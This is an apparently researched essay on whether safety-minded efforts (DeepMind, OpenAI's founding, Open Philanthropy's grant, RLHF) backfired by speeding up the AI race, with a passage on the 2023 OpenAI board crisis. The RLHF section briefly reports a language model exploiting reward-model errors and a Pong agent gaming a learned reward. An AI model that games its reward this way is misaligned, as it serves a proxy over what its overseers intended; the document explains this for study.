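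Hassabis presented the move as a way to get time for the "big picture" as AGI comes close, and he may be able to do more for safety at that level than by managing product releases. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that they saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that nobody had inherited the title of chief executive. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

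Kavukcuoglu is an insider who has been at DeepMind for 13 years, but he still faces commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by then, and Pichai asked for faster work in his message. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) adds that several top researchers had left for competitors. A lab in that position has strong reasons to cut delays, including delays for safety.

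### The case for DeepMind

In 2013, Google had Hinton, enormous amounts of money and a chief executive who dismissed worries about extinction as sentimental. DeepMind's defenders can argue that if Google was going to build very powerful AI anyway, it was better to have people who took the danger seriously lead the work. On this view, the AI-risk community brought some of its own concerns into a competitor that was coming regardless, more than it created a new one.

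There is some evidence for this. DeepMind has employed safety researchers for years, and some of them worked with OpenAI on the 2017 paper that introduced a method for training AI from human preferences. AI companies also seem to have been fairly cautious about releasing new models until late 2022. But Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and five months after its launch Hassabis told him "This is wartime". A leader's caution helps much less if it lasts only until a rival gets ahead.

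DeepMind's scientific record is easier to defend. Its program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists had been trying to do for decades. According to Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind*, the company announced in 2022 the release of more than 200 million predicted structures, covering virtually all known proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Google's money helped because it let researchers pursue problems with no obvious product.

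AlphaFold counts towards whether founding DeepMind was good or bad overall, but it does not make an AI catastrophe any less likely, so it cannot show that the founding didn't backfire. Someone could believe that DeepMind raised the risk slightly and still think the world is better off for it, if the medical benefits are large. Hassabis seems content with the result. When an interviewer for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) asked how the 2010 plan had turned out, he said its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps".

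Much of the disagreement depends on whether a race was inevitable. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was, in which case a safety-minded lab inside Google looks clearly better than the alternative. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, and thinks Mallaby's own evidence suggests that Musk and Altman started the race for personal reasons. If so, DeepMind may have done the most harm indirectly, because its sale gave control of the leading AGI project to the man Musk least trusted with it, and Musk responded by funding another.

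## OpenAI: a second lab founded to counter the first

OpenAI began as an attempt to keep Google from controlling AGI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Their co-founders included Greg Brockman, a software engineer, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had gone to Google with Geoffrey Hinton. In 2024 Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, which led to the release of many of the emails in which the founders had planned the lab. The emails are better evidence of the founders' thinking at the time than their later statements, though each side had reasons to publish selectively.

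### The argument in Altman's emails

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" (quoted from an exhibit in the archive Tech Emails). A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

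A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a plan. The lab would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely spread power seemed safest to him. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the project: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk answered "Agree on all".

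The reasoning in the two emails comes to roughly this:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AGI.
2. As things stand, Google will probably develop it first.
3. That would be worse than a nonprofit developing it first.
4. A new nonprofit has a realistic chance of beating Google.
5. So it would be good to start one.

The conclusion also needs a premise that neither email mentions, which is that starting the lab won't make Google, or anyone else, more dangerous.

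Altman was probably right that nobody could stop AGI for good. But a delay of five or ten years might have been possible, and it would have mattered a lot to people who thought safety research needed time. According to Isaacson, Musk also met President Obama alone that month, explained the risk and suggested regulation. He came away thinking that Obama understood but wouldn't act. One meeting is weak evidence that regulation was hopeless. Altman and Musk had also been planning a public letter on regulation, but in the June email Altman suggested holding it back until the lab was under way.

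Google did have a lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent. Musk was much less reliable on how close Google was to AGI. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever, who knew the research far better, replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. If AGI was a decade or more away, the founders had time to try other things first.

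OpenAI's founders feared that AI might escape human control, and also that one person or company might use it to rule everyone else. A nonprofit that shared its work would plausibly do better than Google at preventing the second. It is less clear why it would do better at preventing the first, since an AI that nobody can control is just as dangerous if a nonprofit builds it. Hassabis already took the risk of losing control seriously, yet Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

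Altman's judgement that a new lab could compete with Google holds up best. By December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without dramatic changes at 0%, but within two years OpenAI had the most capable language model anyone had published.

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for staff from the day it was announced. That day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning. Two months after the launch, Musk was telling him that they had to hire the best people in the world or DeepMind would whip them. A bidding war for staff isn't dangerous in itself, but this one shows how quickly a second lab can make people at both labs feel hurried.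 *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later critique, argues that having a close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous.

### Where the plan came from

Musk and Altman both knew Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns that competing projects may neglect safety in order to finish first. It also warns that a project with a large enough lead could take control of the world. Someone who worries mostly about races should want fewer labs. OpenAI's founders acted on the worry about a single winner, which may be a reason to want more.

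In January 2015 Musk, Hassabis and Sutskever attended a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The conference gave Musk a way to spend money on the problem without creating a new competitor, and he then gave $10 million for safety research. It is hard to say how much the conference contributed to OpenAI's founding, because Altman doesn't mention it in his first emails.

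Musk gave a more personal explanation in 2026, when he testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and decided it was an open-source nonprofit.

A single insult doesn't explain Musk's decision to found OpenAI, though he and Page argued about AI often, so Page's attitude could well have mattered. Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, but The New York Times (2023), which spoke to two of the guests, places it at his party in 2015. Musk's birthday is 28 June, so if the newspaper is right, the quarrel almost certainly came after he had agreed to Altman's plan. If Isaacson is right, Musk spent two years trying other things before he founded a lab.

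The dates also complicate Mallaby's story of a double-cross after DeepMind's board meeting in August 2015. The meeting can't have given Musk the idea, since he had accepted Altman's mission and governance seven weeks earlier. Isaacson's account puts the meeting before May, early enough to have been a cause, but he gives no exact date and Mallaby does. Musk may still have learned at the meeting how far DeepMind had got. If anything, the emails make his conduct look worse than in Mallaby's version, because he sat on DeepMind's safety board after agreeing to help start a competitor.

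### Objections to openness

At the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. He and Musk expected that many AIs, used by many people, would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Six days later, Scott Alexander published the best-known objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex.

Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI long enough to be sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has an advantage because skipping the tests saves time. People had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and build enough of a lead to test properly. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, the lead disappears, and Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

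If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, openness prevents a monopoly with little risk. But if AI leaps from far below human intelligence to far above it within weeks, which researchers call a hard takeoff, and is also hard to control, openness could kill everyone. Alexander thought the founders were accepting this risk to avoid much smaller harms, such as one company dominating software as Microsoft once did. He answered their worst fear, that a company might secretly build an AI stronger than any government, a little too quickly. He replied that even rule by Page would be far better than extinction. That is true, but someone who thinks dictatorship is much more likely than extinction could still reasonably choose openness.

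The founders saw the essay. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is hidden in the published version wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world. The writer linked to Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument accurately and largely accepted it, and Musk replied "Yup" to his email. Sutskever wrote that as they got closer to building AI, it would make sense "to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

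The founders were partly open about this view. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that the lab might eventually hold back a dangerous technology. An early plan for the bylaws also required the board's consent before anyone released technology that could endanger humanity. But Sutskever's reply covers only what OpenAI would publish, not whether a second well-funded lab would leave everyone less time for testing even if it published nothing.

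*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper Bostrom had in circulation by August 2016, separates the control problem (getting an AI to do what its designers intend) from the political problem (getting the people who hold it to use it for the common good). Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI only modestly. He worried more that it would narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months after the rest of it works. A developer with a year's lead can take those six months and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead can't, unless every close competitor also waits. The same goes for safety measures that make an AI slower or weaker.

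Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. He was sceptical that many AIs would restrain one another, because copies of the same open design might all share the same flaw. He also said that computing power matters more when everyone has the same algorithms. That favoured Google, which OpenAI was founded to counter and which had more computing power than anyone. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, made much the same point to Musk in January 2018. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, he wrote, it might be making things worse by helping Google for free.

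Other people who had thought about AI risk favoured openness. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, so a careless individual could not simply download it and switch it on. That has been broadly right so far. Hibbard was more afraid of large secret projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement about openness both within and outside the AI safety community. So it would be unfair to say that the founders ignored an expert consensus. Waiting a year for more research would have given them Bostrom's careful list of considerations but no clear recommendation.

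### Money and control

OpenAI needed far more money to beat Google than its founders had expected. At the launch they announced $1 billion in commitments, and Musk had promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He eventually put in $38 million, according to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*.

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that computing had become so important because researchers could now combine hundreds of chips to run a single huge experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later Sutskever estimated that building AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. In a collection of emails published to answer Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) says Musk and the others agreed that summer that a for-profit company was the next step.

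They then fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, the title of chief executive and what he called "initial control". On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Six years later Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to fire Altman.

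The two criticized themselves just as harshly. They said they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their decisions. And because planning for success had seemed so arrogant, they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success". They wrote this 21 months after announcing a lab to build AGI safely. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and the negotiations ended.

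In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google. He wanted to merge it into Tesla, but OpenAI's staff refused. Brockman's long reply shows the founders' position at its most divided. Brockman wrote "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and said that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. He also proposed growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and said he was confident that OpenAI would solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Musk left the board in February.

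OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in charge. Altman was already discussing an investment of several billion dollars. The founders had chosen a nonprofit to be free of the need to make money, but they couldn't keep up with Google that way.

### Musk v. Altman

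Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the charity he helped found. CGTN (2026) quotes his testimony that he "didn't want to pave the road to hell with good intentions". According to Quartz (2026), he said he would have accepted a small for-profit subsidiary "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". That statement is hard to reconcile with his actions in 2017, when his wealth manager registered a for-profit company for OpenAI and Musk demanded most of the shares.

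*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Neither the judge nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, so the verdict isn't evidence either way. The emails are more useful because they show that within two years all the main founders were willing to give up the pure nonprofit, and that they disagreed mostly about who should be in charge.

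### How much OpenAI sped up AI

Google already had most of what it needed to build large language models. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all such models, in 2017. OpenAI bet early that these models would keep improving if made much bigger. *Ten years* (2025), Altman's essay for OpenAI's anniversary, traces the bet to 2017, when a language model at the lab learned some of the meaning of text as well as its grammar. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and GPT-3 in May 2020, with 175 billion. Between the two releases, OpenAI published its paper on scaling laws, which gave every other lab a reason to build larger models too.

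Release dates give a rough idea of how far Google trailed OpenAI. Google published T5, with 11 billion parameters, eight months after GPT-2. By December 2020, only seven months after GPT-3 appeared, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a larger model, but it kept Gopher private for another year. Google's PaLM, larger still, came out 23 months after GPT-3.

These gaps may understate OpenAI's effect, because Google had learned from GPT-3 what was possible. *Book review* says that DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019, and quotes Mallaby on how Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. Without a competitor, they might have held that view for years. But Sutskever was at Google until late 2015 and already believed in large neural networks. If he had stayed, Google might well have bet on scaling without OpenAI.

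Models like GPT-3 plausibly appeared six months to two and a half years earlier because of OpenAI, most likely somewhat over a year. This estimate is a judgement based on a handful of dates, and someone who thinks Google would have stayed sceptical could defend a higher figure.

For AGI, the range should be wider, perhaps from almost nothing to three years. The effect would be small if chip supply mostly sets the pace, because labs that started later could catch up quickly with better and cheaper chips. It would be large if investors needed to see a working product before spending hundreds of billions of dollars, which is roughly what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

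On Bostrom's reasoning, closer competition may be a stronger reason than the lost year to think that founding OpenAI backfired. In 2015 Google was far enough ahead that it could perhaps have stopped for six months to work on safety, but by 2020 it would have fallen behind if it had. Google's lead wouldn't have lasted forever, since Facebook and Baidu also had serious labs, but neither had set out to build AGI before Google did.

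### The founders' defence

Altman defends the for-profit arm by saying that there was no other way to pay for the work. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he repeated this in court. His argument is convincing if OpenAI had to be among the leading labs, since Google was spending about $1 billion a year on DeepMind. But OpenAI's own 2018 charter says that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. It could have stayed small and done safety research, though that would have meant leaving the lead to Google.

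The founders can also point out that they turned down Musk's money when it came with control. This is probably the best evidence that they meant what they said about dictatorship, because they believed that working with him gave them their best chance of success. It is weaker evidence that power at OpenAI ended up widely shared. Even Altman's plan of June 2015 had only a small group, five outsiders and founders, deciding what was good for the world.

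In *Ten years* Altman also defends OpenAI's policy of releasing early versions of its technology to give people and society time to adapt, calling it one of the lab's best decisions. He has a point, because governments and the public might have had much less warning if Google had developed AI quietly for another few years. But the same releases also brought in investors and competitors, so society may have had less time to act on the warning it got.

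OpenAI did achieve its original aim of providing a counterweight to Google, which no longer has AGI development to itself. But anyone who distrusts the leading lab can use the same argument to start another, so it gives no reason to stop at two. In 2023 Musk, who by then distrusted OpenAI as well, told Isaacson that he needed to "focus on making AI safe. That's why I'm starting an AI company."

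## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and the board that lost control

Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI from the inside, whereas Musk had responded to his distrust of one lab by starting another. In 2017 the foundation granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board.

The foundation wrote on a public grant page that it thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, and above all on the chance to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues". It disagreed with how OpenAI had described the risks at its launch, because sharing AI widely might reduce them or make them worse. OpenAI's later statements had come closer to the foundation's view, and the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected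 some in future.

The same page disclosed conflicts of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers discount the foundation's judgement, but it didn't make the advisers disinterested. However, few people in 2017 understood both AI risk and current AI research, and avoiding everyone with ties to a lab would have excluded some of the best-informed advisers.

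### Hoffman's objections

The best-known criticism at the time came from the blogger Ben Hoffman, who published two posts in April 2017. The first, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argues that a close competitor would make DeepMind hurry. But Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab's research had much to do with superintelligence. In that case, he argued, the harm would come from diverting resources from AI safety. The grant was larger than the foundation's recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined, and it would also use up a good deal of Karnofsky's time. Newcomers who wanted to work on AI safety would find a lab that mostly made AI more capable.

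Hoffman's worry about a race has held up much better than his worry about diversion, because OpenAI's research turned out to be very important. A foundation that adopted his best guess in 2017 would have worried mainly about wasting attention.

His readers disputed the race argument too. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI groups before OpenAI existed, so one reader thought it was wrong to describe a race between two labs. Another thought DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, because its victory over the Korean champion Lee Sedol had alarmed governments in Asia. A third argued that researchers would take safety more seriously if they heard about it from a lab with impressive results.

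The second post, Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argues that OpenAI must have been getting something besides money for the seat. The $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced, so some people thought the seat was cheap. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have had another reason to agree, and the obvious candidate was the foundation's public support.

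### The money and the endorsement

One of Hoffman's readers pointed out that the billion dollars was a pledge. Much of it never came, including most of what Musk had promised. OpenAI spent roughly $32 million in 2017, so a grant of $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of its costs. Hoffman replied that if the money did matter, the foundation was helping to expand an organisation that increased AI risk.

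Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later reread messages from the period and discussed them with Karnofsky. He thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm a little before 2019. Its other donors might also have given more. He describes Altman's attitude as "hey would you like to join in on this?", and hopes the foundation slowed OpenAI down by taking part. Moskovitz is not a neutral source, but his account fits Altman's original plan to have him help govern the lab.

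Someone replied to Moskovitz that research is unpredictable, so extra money buys extra chances of a breakthrough. As an invented example, suppose each big experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result that impresses investors. A lab with only $30 million then has a 26% chance of at least one such result. If it already has $100 million, another $30 million raises its chance from about 63% to 73%. The grant's effect therefore depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere.

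The whole grant would have covered about 11 months of OpenAI's spending at the 2017 rate. Other donors would probably have replaced some of it, so refusing the grant would plausibly have delayed OpenAI by a few months. The grant probably had even less effect on later years, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023.

The endorsement is harder to measure than the money, and may have mattered more. Hoffman imagined someone who came to the subject a year later, saw OpenAI on the foundation's list of safety grants, and took this as the consensus of people who had studied the problem. A reader replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Amodei and Christiano, for example, were working there before the grant. But people who feared AGI had more reason than most engineers to hesitate before joining a company that was building it,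 and the foundation's approval could have been decisive for them. If it brought in even twenty good researchers who stayed for several years, their work was probably worth more to OpenAI than the money. Nobody seems to have counted how many people it persuaded, and some of those who joined worked on safety.

### From one board seat to a vote

Karnofsky had one vote on the board. Moskovitz says Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. This is difficult to check because board meetings are private. Karnofsky left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic. So one of the relationships the foundation disclosed in 2017 led to it losing the seat. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, also joined the board in 2021.

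Another director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had joined in November 2018. She testified in Musk's lawsuit that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, because it seemed built to resist pressure from investors. On paper, the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm and could dismiss its chief executive, and Microsoft had no vote.

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman. Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora, voted for it. The following month Toner said the reason was a lack of trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023).

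The 2026 trial added detail about that lack of trust. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Altman told the court that he was honest and had not tried to deceive the board.

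Toner's distinction between trust and safety is less sharp than it sounds, because directors who can't rely on the chief executive's reports can't tell whether the company is taking safety seriously. McCauley explained in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026) that the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, but the jury never ruled on this.

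### Why legal authority failed

The board had the legal power to fire Altman, and no court overturned its decision. It lost because other people could take away most of what it controlled.

First, the directors' decision came as a surprise. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning and could not get clear answers afterwards about their reasons. Courthouse News quotes him calling the board's handling "amateur city". OpenAI's staff also had little explanation. Greg Brockman announced that he was leaving with Altman, and McCauley said the directors heard that the two men were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup".

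Within 24 hours, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar, and it went on to offer jobs to all of them. Nadella acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*).

That made it much easier for employees to threaten to resign, and nearly all of them did. Some were no doubt loyal to Altman, or angry with directors who wouldn't explain themselves. Many also owned stakes that would have lost much of their value if the company had fallen apart. Sutskever estimated in court that his own stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026.

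The remaining directors now had to choose between taking Altman back and governing an almost empty company. Keeping him out might have defeated their purpose, since the same people would have built the same technology inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit had authority. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

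Altman returned after five days. According to California Insider, his conditions included removing the old board and having Nadella approve the new one. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said that Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI, but his job offer to the staff had made such a demand unnecessary.

The directors could have prepared better. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence about Altman, but the directors apparently gave much less thought to how employees and Microsoft would react. A clear public explanation on the first day might have kept more of the staff on their side. Warning Microsoft might also have helped, though it would have risked alerting Altman.

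Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the ones who left. During 2024 OpenAI broke up her team and another that studied how to keep very capable AI under human control, and Campbell resigned. When OpenAI's lawyer asked her about the vast computing power that AI development needs, she said commercial products needed it but the mission didn't necessarily.

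### What the foundation controls now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have completely sidelined the nonprofit's board, but the attorneys general of two states stopped it. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025), a podcast episode from a career-advice charity, describes their 2025 settlement with OpenAI, in which the business accepted 20 requirements meant to keep it serving its original purpose.

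The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the company. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer put the foundation's stake at $200 billion, a little under a quarter of investors' $852 billion valuation of the company. A stake that size wouldn't normally give it control, so the foundation relies on a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

This is much the same power the board had in 2023, and it has the same weakness. If the foundation removed a popular chief executive, the staff could threaten to leave again, and more companies would now be eager to hire them. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company's board. He would therefore be on both sides of any dispute between them.

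The requirements that the attorneys general imposed may prove more useful. A state official who enforces them doesn't have to keep OpenAI's engineers happy, so a threat of mass resignation should influence that official less. But officials can only act on what they find out, and they know less about the company than its directors do.

It is also unclear whether the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that it had handed over a lot of value in both the 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed its version of the facts was true. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether there was any part of the mission the nonprofit couldn't afford to pursue, Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job.

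### Whether more study would have helped

Karnofsky offered a fair standard for judging the grant in January 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He said that a foundation should not act on a theory that "a little bit more homework" would have shown to be wrong. He said it should investigate the downsides until it is learning little from further work, then go ahead if the benefits still seem to outweigh them.

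Open Philanthropy could not have predicted the events of November 2023 by doing more research in 2017, when OpenAI had a few dozen employees, no for-profit arm and no investment from Microsoft. But it could have asked what a director can do when the staff side with the chief executive. It would probably have found that a director can do little unless the board has its own sources of information, allies among the employees and a way to pay for computing without its largest investor. DeepMind's oversight board had already failed after one meeting in 2015, though it isn't clear how much Open Philanthropy knew about that.

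The question became much more concrete in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took its first billion dollars from Microsoft. Karnofsky was on the board at the time. A few weeks spent studying what would happen if the board and Microsoft disagreed might have led to better terms, such as limits on Microsoft's freedom to hire OpenAI's staff. But such limits can conflict with competition law, and OpenAI badly needed the money, so even a director who saw the problem clearly might have lost the argument.

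The board lost control partly because of a lack of knowledge, but mostly because of incentives. 80,000 Hours quotes a paper by the nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui and two colleagues, who expected protecting the charity's interests to be "a heroic task" because the incentives to make a profit were so strong. They wrote this after the firing, but people could have made the same general point in 2017.

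The best defence of the grant is that it was a cheap bet with a large possible payoff. Karnofsky said on the podcast that his job was to find ten things to do and have nine of them "fail embarrassingly", because one big success could make up for the rest. For $30 million, the foundation got several years of access to the lab that went on to lead the field. Two years after Karnofsky left, the board fired the chief executive, and for a few days it was quite plausible that he would stay fired. If he had, many of the grant's critics would probably think better of it. But the grant deserves only a little credit for the firing, since it had run out by then and Toner was the only director with an obvious link to the foundation.

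It seems fairer to call the grant a disappointment than a backfire. The money probably sped OpenAI up by a few months at most, and Open Philanthropy's influence didn't last. That judgement would change if the endorsement brought in many talented people who then worked on making AI more capable.

Karnofsky rejected the claim that OpenAI had been bad for the world, though he called the question highly debatable. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and was more concerned about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He said this ten months before the board fired Altman. He has since joined Anthropic, so the episode doesn't seem to have put him off trying to reduce risk from inside an AI company. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*,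 an interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that a frontier lab can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that its competitors might copy.

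## Learning from human feedback: safety research that made products work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, is a cheap safety measure that competitors have already copied on a huge scale. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 to make AI systems do what people intend. Five years later it helped turn a language model that was awkward to use into ChatGPT, so its critics suspect that it sped up the AI race more than it improved safety.

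### How the method works

In reinforcement learning an AI acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so as to earn more. In a video game the reward can simply be the score. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can recognise one, and RLHF relies on that. For a language model it usually goes like this:

1. People write good answers to some sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
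2. The model writes several answers to each of many other requests, and people rank them.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to the rankings. This is a second neural network that gives any answer a score, *r*.
4. The language model practises on new requests and adjusts to earn higher scores from the reward model.

To fit the reward model, engineers take each pair of answers and try to make this loss as small as possible:

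loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person will prefer the first answer. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue. Answer A explains it, answer B lists more questions about the sky, and a person prefers A. If the reward model gives A 0.5 and B 1.5, it predicts a 27% chance that the person will prefer A, and the loss is 1.31. After training moves the scores to 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, the predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Over thousands of such pairs, the network learns patterns that also apply to answers nobody has ranked.

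In the last step, the language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which is only an approximation. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, β × log(new probability ÷ old probability), which grows as the model becomes more likely to give an answer than it was after the first step. If β is 0.1 and an answer with a score of 1.5 has become 20 times as likely, the penalty is about 0.3 and the final score is about 1.2.

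### Why safety researchers built it

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. Dario Amodei and Shane Legg were co-authors. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. The learned reward could also go wrong. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an AI playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

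Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate what it does and train it on their evaluations. He expected this to fail once AI did things people couldn't judge, and he wanted to work on that problem, for example by having AI systems help the judges. But most researchers he talked to thought human evaluation was too expensive to be practical at all. The 2017 paper showed that it could be affordable, with the human labour for an Atari game costing about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

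The researchers also knew that the method could make AI more useful. They wrote in their introduction that handling hard-to-specify goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They presented this as a benefit and didn't discuss whether it might also speed up an AI race.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is different from doing what someone asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories. InstructGPT, the version trained with human feedback, wrote the story.

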